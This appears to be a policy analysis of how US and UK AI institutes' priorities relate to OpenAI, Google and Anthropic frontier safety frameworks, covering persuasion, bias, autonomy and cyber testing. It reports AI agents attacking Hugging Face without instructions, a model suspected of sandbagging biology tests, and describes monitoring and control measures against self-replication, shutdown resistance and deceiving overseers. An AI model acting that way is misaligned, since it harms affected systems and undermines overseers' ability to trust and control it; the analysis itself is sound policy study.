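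Suppose Larkspur, the invented company, asks the government to assess a model it is developing. Officials run the benchmark, and the agency's director decides that the model is covered. Larkspur may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run power networks. Larkspur and the government can choose those partners together. Larkspur could offer less than 30 days, and it could have declined to take part.

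Under Larkspur's own framework, a model counts as dangerous if it breaks into five of twenty mock networks. The company can't match that threshold to the government's unless officials disclose theirs, and the order commits agencies to sharing assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Without those assessments, Larkspur can't use the government's benchmark to improve its tests. Sharing them, however, could let the benchmark influence Larkspur's framework without outsiders noticing.

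The Congressional Research Service noted that developers might decline to take part in the arrangement, agencies might define covered models too narrowly, and the review might be too short to find the danger. It also saw the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as building human values into models, towards AI security, such as protecting systems from attack.

Chemical and biological misuse falls outside the benchmark. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not become a covered frontier model. The institute can still test for chemical and biological misuse under its own agreements, but the government's newest and most prominent review process covers only one of the three risks that Lutnick named.

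The order also doesn't directly address models that attack systems without being told to. Trump told prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI agents to break into computers, which assumes that a person is behind the attack. A hacking benchmark would measure whether a model can break in, but not how likely it is to try when its instructions call for something else. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which the company disclosed in July, is much closer to the problem of models attacking without instructions to do so.

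Trump followed the order on 5 June with a memorandum on national-security agencies' use of AI, which requires them to ensure that any system they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The government was therefore still concerned with control over AI systems, but here as a requirement for the systems its own agencies use. According to Hindustan Times, the memorandum's section on AI threats mentions security officials but not the institute.

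### The unpublished framework

Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that officials had finished the voluntary testing framework by its deadline. The framework consists of cybersecurity assessments. According to CBS News, it was still confidential on 10 September, and neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say whether they had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and he called the process "productive".

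The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. The government responded with 132 pages, almost all blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The pages revealed little beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the national cyber director's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

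There is a good case for keeping some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to score below the threshold, and a hostile state could learn which attacks the agency worries about most. These reasons apply more strongly to the test questions than to the rules, such as who reviews the results and what happens when a model crosses the threshold.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the National Security Agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside government checks the decision. It proposes bringing in government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. They could check the benchmark without making it public, although this would add time to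 a review that lasts 30 days at most.

### "Super intelligence" and the same three risks

In late September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official documents. For now, the new term covers the same technologies, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The US institute then took its third name. NIST changed "AI" to "SI" throughout the institute's remit and simplified some references to its own laboratories, but otherwise kept Lutnick's text. Staff should still focus on demonstrable risks, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the named examples.

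The administration did return to questions of control in the voluntary accord it signed with leading companies the same month. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). They also promised safeguards against cyber, biological and chemical threats and against unauthorised access to technical systems. Alignment goes well beyond the institute's named risks, but the companies' own teams and outside auditors are to do the monitoring. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights group, asked in the Associated Press story what role government testing would play if the largest companies were also setting up their own evaluations or hiring outsiders to do them.

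Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to make recommendations on subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity and how AI companies report breaches. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, argued that the administration's framing of model safety as a security matter was overshadowing risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Others told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

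In June 2026, a House committee unanimously advanced a bill that would make the institute permanent and give it $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is twice its current funding, which had not risen for two years despite the extra work on foreign models. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the institute would eventually need closer to $100 million. At a hearing in July, he said that OpenAI's loss of control over its agents showed how urgent the institute's mission was, although loss of control is not among the risks listed in its remit.

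## Whether developers' categories followed after 2025

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion on 15 April 2025, two months after the UK institute changed its name and about two months before the US institute did. If the institutes' priorities drove developers' lists of hazards, those lists should have changed in line with the institutes' new remits. OpenAI's change does not fit this pattern well, because the UK institute went on studying manipulation and the US institute had not yet received its new instructions.

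The two remits also differed on manipulation and autonomy. A developer that followed the UK institute after 2025 would have kept both as categories, while one that followed the US institute could have dropped them, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick mentioned similar hazards only in foreign systems.

Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks in February 2025, too early to show much response to the institutes' priorities. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have revised theirs since, and OpenAI gave detailed reasons for its changes.

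### OpenAI's list before and after

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI also created "research categories" for abilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet qualify for tracking, and promised to study these threats and work on ways to measure them. Research categories have no High or Critical thresholds of their own, so a worrying test result in one does not by itself delay a release.

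In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new laws. This document added harmful manipulation to OpenAI's hazard categories. Microsoft had used the same title for its own framework in February 2025.

| Hazard | First framework, December 2023 | Second version, April 2025 | Legal document, May 2026 | GPT-6.2 ratings, November 2026 |
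|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Three tiers | High |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research category | Named, still under study | Not a tracked category |
| Cyber offence | Tracked | Tracked | Three tiers | Critical |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | Removed | Named, no tiers | Not a tracked category |
| Self-improvement | Tracked as part of autonomy | Tracked | Part of loss of control | High for the Astra model |
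| Self-replication and long unsupervised action | Tracked as part of autonomy | Research categories | Part of loss of control, provisional tiers | Not a tracked category |
| Bias | Not tracked | Not tracked | Not named | Not a tracked category |

Since April 2025 OpenAI has tracked a capability only if the risk it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Four of these criteria closely match those Meta had published ten weeks earlier, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Meta's framework had partly informed them. OpenAI added "measurable", meaning that it can build or adopt a test that closely tracks the potential for harm. It defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

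The footnote is unusually direct evidence that a competitor influenced how OpenAI chooses which hazards to evaluate. OpenAI also wrote that it takes feedback, where appropriate, from academics, independent experts, the Frontier Model Forum and "the U.S. government and its partners". Officials may have influenced that choice too, but OpenAI did not credit them with any particular change.

OpenAI did come closer to the institutes when it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research categories. That left biological and chemical weapons, which both institutes test for, as the only weapons it tracks. OpenAI's reason was that much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so nobody outside a classified setting can study the risk fully. Biden's 2024 memorandum had also left nuclear tests out of the US institute's work. OpenAI may have followed the memorandum, or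 the same secrecy rules may have led the company and the White House to similar decisions. Either way, OpenAI planned to consult national-security officials about nuclear risk, so security agencies had more to do with this change than the UK institute did.

### Two companies, opposite decisions on manipulation

OpenAI wrote that it removed persuasion because such risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", citing its definition of severe harm, and because many of them need solutions at a "systemic or societal level". It did not go through the criteria one by one.

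Persuasion meets some of these criteria more easily than that suggests. A model at the top of OpenAI's 2023 persuasion scale could talk enough people out of treatment during an epidemic to kill thousands. No existing tool can do that, so the risk would be both severe and net new. The other criteria are harder to meet. An experiment can show that a conversation changed someone's opinion, but not how many people would die as a result. Manipulation also fits the last criterion as poorly here as it did in Meta's framework.

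OpenAI moved parts of its old persuasion category, which had included deception and social engineering, into other categories. The 2025 version counts social engineering as part of long-range autonomy, a research category for models that carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. Another research category, "undermining safeguards", includes deceiving the people or systems that oversee a model. OpenAI therefore stopped tracking persuasion of the public but kept studying persuasion that could help a model attack a system or escape control.

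Critics noticed the removal at once. In his long commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risk areas, and warned that the company's own list of changes was incomplete. Fortune (2025) reported a more mixed reaction. Several people praised the clearer categories and the emphasis on models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but his complaint was that it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose).

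Manipulation returned to an OpenAI document thirteen months later, when the *Frontier Governance Framework* listed harmful manipulation alongside cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control. The framework defined it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI set capability tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation, which is therefore not a tracked category. It called its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argued that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before release.

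If OpenAI found that a new model could change opinion across a whole country, the consequences would depend on which document applied. Under the 2023 framework, the model would have rated "high" for persuasion, and OpenAI could not have released it until safeguards lowered the rating. Under the 2025 framework, the formal assessment would not cover the result, although OpenAI's usage policies would still ban political campaigning with the model. Under the 2026 document, OpenAI would have to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable, with no tier to judge it against.

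Google moved in the opposite direction. Its first framework, in May 2024, did not track manipulation. By September 2026, Google was raising its security requirements for three dangerous capabilities, namely manipulation, CBRN and cyber, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Manipulation therefore has a practical consequence at Google that it lacks at OpenAI. However, such requirements mainly protect a model from theft and would do little about a manipulative model that Google chose to release.

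The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that several developers, not just Google, had added sections on harmful manipulation during 2025. Google and OpenAI were dealing with the same two institutes, with the same remits, throughout, so a change in those remits can't explain why Google took up manipulation and OpenAI dropped it.

The UK institute's work could still have encouraged Google, because the institute published more on persuasion after its renaming than before. OpenAI's definition is weaker evidence of the institute's influence. It covers organised campaigns that affect public opinion and democracy, whereas the institute also studies emotional dependence on chatbots and advice that leaves users worse off. OpenAI would probably have included some of these more personal harms if it had taken the category from the institute.

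### Bias was not there to drop

The UK government excluded bias from its institute's work in February 2025. The large developers had no tracked category to remove, because their first frameworks had all left bias out. The frameworks' treatment of bias is therefore not evidence of whether developers follow the institutes.

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI listed work on bias, along with hallucination and misuse, as part of its wider approach to safety. In 2025 it described preventing bias in its products as a subject of continuing research, and linked to its own study of fairness in chatbots. This kind of work can be careful and useful, but OpenAI has not set a level of bias at which it promises to delay a model.

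OpenAI's 2025 criteria would keep bias out of its categories even if the company wanted to reconsider. For example, a model that helps banks decide on loans might wrongly turn down applicants from one ethnic group. The total harm could be very large if many banks used the model, and a test could measure the difference in approval rates. But ordinary software and human loan officers already discriminate, so the harm is not clearly net new. A bank could also correct its decisions once someone found the pattern, though too late for a family that had already lost a house.

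A developer could also stop testing for bias, or stop publishing the results, without changing its framework. If the UK government's exclusion of bias had any effect on companies, it would more likely appear in what they test and publish than in their frameworks.

### Autonomy after the US remit

In April 2025, OpenAI split autonomy into three parts. It kept self-improvement as a tracked category because a hard-to-follow acceleration in AI research could have severe, irreversible consequences. It moved long-range autonomy and "autonomous replication and adaptation", a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, to the research categories. OpenAI wrote that the threat models for both were not yet mature enough for tracking.

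In April 2025, OpenAI removed self-replication, the scenario that outside researchers had brought into the first frameworks, from its tracked categories. Lutnick left autonomy off his list about two months later, so OpenAI can't have been following his remit. Nor was it obviously following the UK institute, which made autonomous systems one of its six areas in May 2025.

Self-improvement, the part that OpenAI kept, has since become more important. A model reaches the High level if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The Critical level requires full automation of AI research. One sign would be a model that, for several months, produced each generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, perhaps four weeks.

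Of the models OpenAI has offered to outsiders, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was the first to reach the High level. Mowshowitz quotes the tests behind the rating in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In one, the model has to find out why OpenAI experiments failed by reading their code and logs. In another, it tries to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy. Mowshowitz thought these tests were too few to give a full picture, but good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company.

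Neither institute's remit lists self-improvement as a separate hazard. Biden's 2024 memorandum had asked the US institute to test for something close to it, but Lutnick did not repeat the request. OpenAI continued to test for self-improvement after the US remit narrowed, and published a rating that required it to take extra precautions.

Google also kept misalignment as a category. In September 2026 it added a tracked tier below its red line for misalignment, as Rijo reported, and another below its red line for CBRN weapons. A lower tier gives a company earlier warning, so Google now has to notice misalignment sooner.

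In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which relies on a roadmap of planned safety work and on risk reports every three to six months. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it wants the whole industry to do. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on, and that the new document is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". If Mowshowitz is right, a hazard can stay on Anthropic's list while the list binds the company less, and counting the categories before and after would not show the change.

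### What the 2026 incidents changed

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without a human directing them, which tested the decision to make long-range autonomy a research category.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 revision, pointed out that cyber was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. A model at the High level for cyber offence needed those safeguards before large-scale use inside the company. A model at that level for biology needed safeguards against misuse by people, and one at that level for self-improvement needed only better security.

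There was also a gap in what OpenAI watched. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring had concentrated on models in use by staff and on its largest training runs, and had not covered all training and other runs in which a model could use tools. OpenAI changed this after the attack:

- It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.
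- It began to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators.
- It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff then can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity.
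- It put the cost of monitoring at about 20% of the computing power used by the activity being monitored.

OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach "beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to revise the framework. In September it introduced *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing unexpected behaviour, and published six reports under it. By November it was requiring safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and had decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and before it is released to the public.

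These changes are larger than any that public records link to a government test. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published a day before that description, still assesses the same three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. The incidents led OpenAI to make control over models a condition at nearly every stage of development, but long-range autonomy did not become a tracked category, so the category names alone don't show the change.

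OpenAI attributed these changes to the attack and to Astra's hacking ability. The US institute's remit still did not mention autonomy. The UK institute had studied autonomy for years and may have helped OpenAI decide how to respond, but OpenAI did not need an institute to alert it to the hazard after its own agents had broken into another company's systems.

### Autonomy inside the weapons tests

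Sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on tests, worried the UK institute and can also affect test results for weapons and cyber offence. OpenAI made it a research category in April 2025, a month before the institute published its agenda. It planned either to find ways to measure the model's real performance or to assume a cautious upper limit.

Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 found little progress in biology since GPT-6, while the outside testers Sequitur Research found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised OpenAI's tests and held back. That is possible and could have affected the model's rating, but the outside tests may simply have measured different skills. Another outside group, SecureBio, found that the model had improved in some respects and become worse in others.

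Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its chapter on CBRN weapons. Even a developer that cared only about weapons would now have a reason to study whether its models behave differently when tested. Autonomy therefore has a place in safety testing even if no government remit names it.

### Tests outside the frameworks

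Developers also test for many harms that their frameworks do not track. For example, OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra has about 23 pages on alignment and 28 on how well monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, all before the results on tracked categories begin on page 71. Health gets about two pages, which include a test of how the model responds to simulated users with mental-health problems. A short section covers safe answers for users under 18.

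Page counts are a crude measure, because an important result can fit in a sentence. But the card shows that a developer can test a hazard extensively after it stops tracking it, or without ever having tracked it. Alignment has no category of its own in the 2025 framework, yet it takes up more of these pages than any topic except monitoring.

The UK institute appears twice in this part of OpenAI's card, as an outside tester of alignment and of monitoring. Its work on autonomy therefore reached OpenAI's published results after the institute was renamed, though not through the tracked categories. This part of the card has no separate heading for the institute's work on persuasion.

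OpenAI has said in advance what it will do if its cyber tests show that a model can attack well-defended systems. Its framework sets no response for when the mental-health test shows that a model responds badly to distressed users, so the company can retrain the model, add a warning or release it as it is.

### Do broad harms belong in a safety framework?

Critics of the UK government's decision on bias feared that harms would be neglected once officials stopped naming them. The same worry applies to company frameworks. Developers have limited staff and little time before a release, so they will test first for whatever could delay the launch or embarrass them in front of a government partner. If manipulation has no threshold and no government tester regularly asks about it, tests for it are an obvious thing for a manager to cut to save two weeks, even if nobody has decided that manipulation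 is unimportant.

OpenAI responds that other parts of the company already do this work. It bans the use of its products for political campaigning, investigates influence operations, and sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a group that sets standards for showing where digital content came from. In 2025 it also supported state bills on the subject in Florida and California. Its strongest argument is that an influence operation needs accounts, an audience and a way to spread messages, and a laboratory test of the model shows none of these. Monitoring after release can reveal a real campaign and its targets.

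Developers also have reasons to keep the frameworks narrow. OpenAI wrote that it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. If every serious harm could stop a release, staff might argue over small differences in dozens of scores, and thresholds would start to look negotiable. This problem is worst for bias, which has no obvious threshold. Discrimination law also already applies to employers and banks that use a biased model.

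The argument is weaker for manipulation. Monitoring finds a campaign only after it has begun, and a developer can't monitor people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. Monitoring also works poorly when a chatbot gradually changes a user's views without anyone planning it, since there is no campaign to find. Persuasion experiments like the UK institute's can't connect a change of opinion to a catastrophe, so they would support a warning level better than a ban on release.

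A company could set such a level without treating manipulation as strictly as bioweapons. For example, it could promise to publish the result and add monitoring whenever a model changed people's opinions twice as much as its predecessor did. Such a commitment would have fit naturally in OpenAI's research categories, and the weakest part of the company's 2025 decision is that it left persuasion out of those too. The research categories could include hazards that OpenAI could not yet measure well, which is partly why it put nuclear weapons there.

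### Laws, costs and politics

Legal requirements are a more likely cause of manipulation's return in 2026 than either institute. OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets such requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. The EU code lists harmful manipulation among the risks developers have to assess. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as its main policy and did not add manipulation there, which is consistent with including the hazard in the *Frontier Governance Framework* because of a rule rather than a change of mind.

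A small change in OpenAI's wording suggests the same. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it took feedback from the US government and its partners. OpenAI names the US government, the European Commission and other agencies in the equivalent sentence of the legal document. It also credits international standards, a NIST guide to managing AI risk, and METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies, but does not name either institute among these influences.

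Law has also changed what counts as a disaster. The legal document covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. The dollar threshold is at least a hundred times lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework. But the lower threshold does little to bring bias into scope, because discrimination rarely causes its harm in a single incident.

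Cost may help explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion from its categories. The company wrote in 2025 that it was releasing models more often and needed tests it could run quickly and repeatedly. A computer can run a hacking challenge overnight, whereas a good persuasion experiment needs hundreds of volunteers. But cost alone is a poor explanation, because OpenAI later accepted expensive monitoring and long delays to keep its agents under control. It seems willing to spend time and money on a hazard once the danger is obvious.

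OpenAI may also have removed the category for political reasons, since tests of political persuasion could easily have drawn accusations of censorship from the Trump administration. OpenAI did not give this reason, and its stated criteria are enough to explain the decision. But a company with this motive would be unlikely to announce it, and OpenAI introduced the criteria in the same document that removed the category.

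The comparison is strongest as evidence against the simplest claim, that developers add and drop hazards when the institutes do. OpenAI dropped persuasion while the UK institute was still studying it, Google added manipulation, and both companies did more on autonomy once the US remit no longer mentioned it. The comparison provides much less evidence about weapons and cyber offence, because the institutes' priorities there never changed. If the UK institute's regular testing has kept a company from weakening its cyber threshold, the company's framework would look the same as it does now. Finding out would require an institute to stop testing for cyber offence while the threat, the law and the politics stayed the same.
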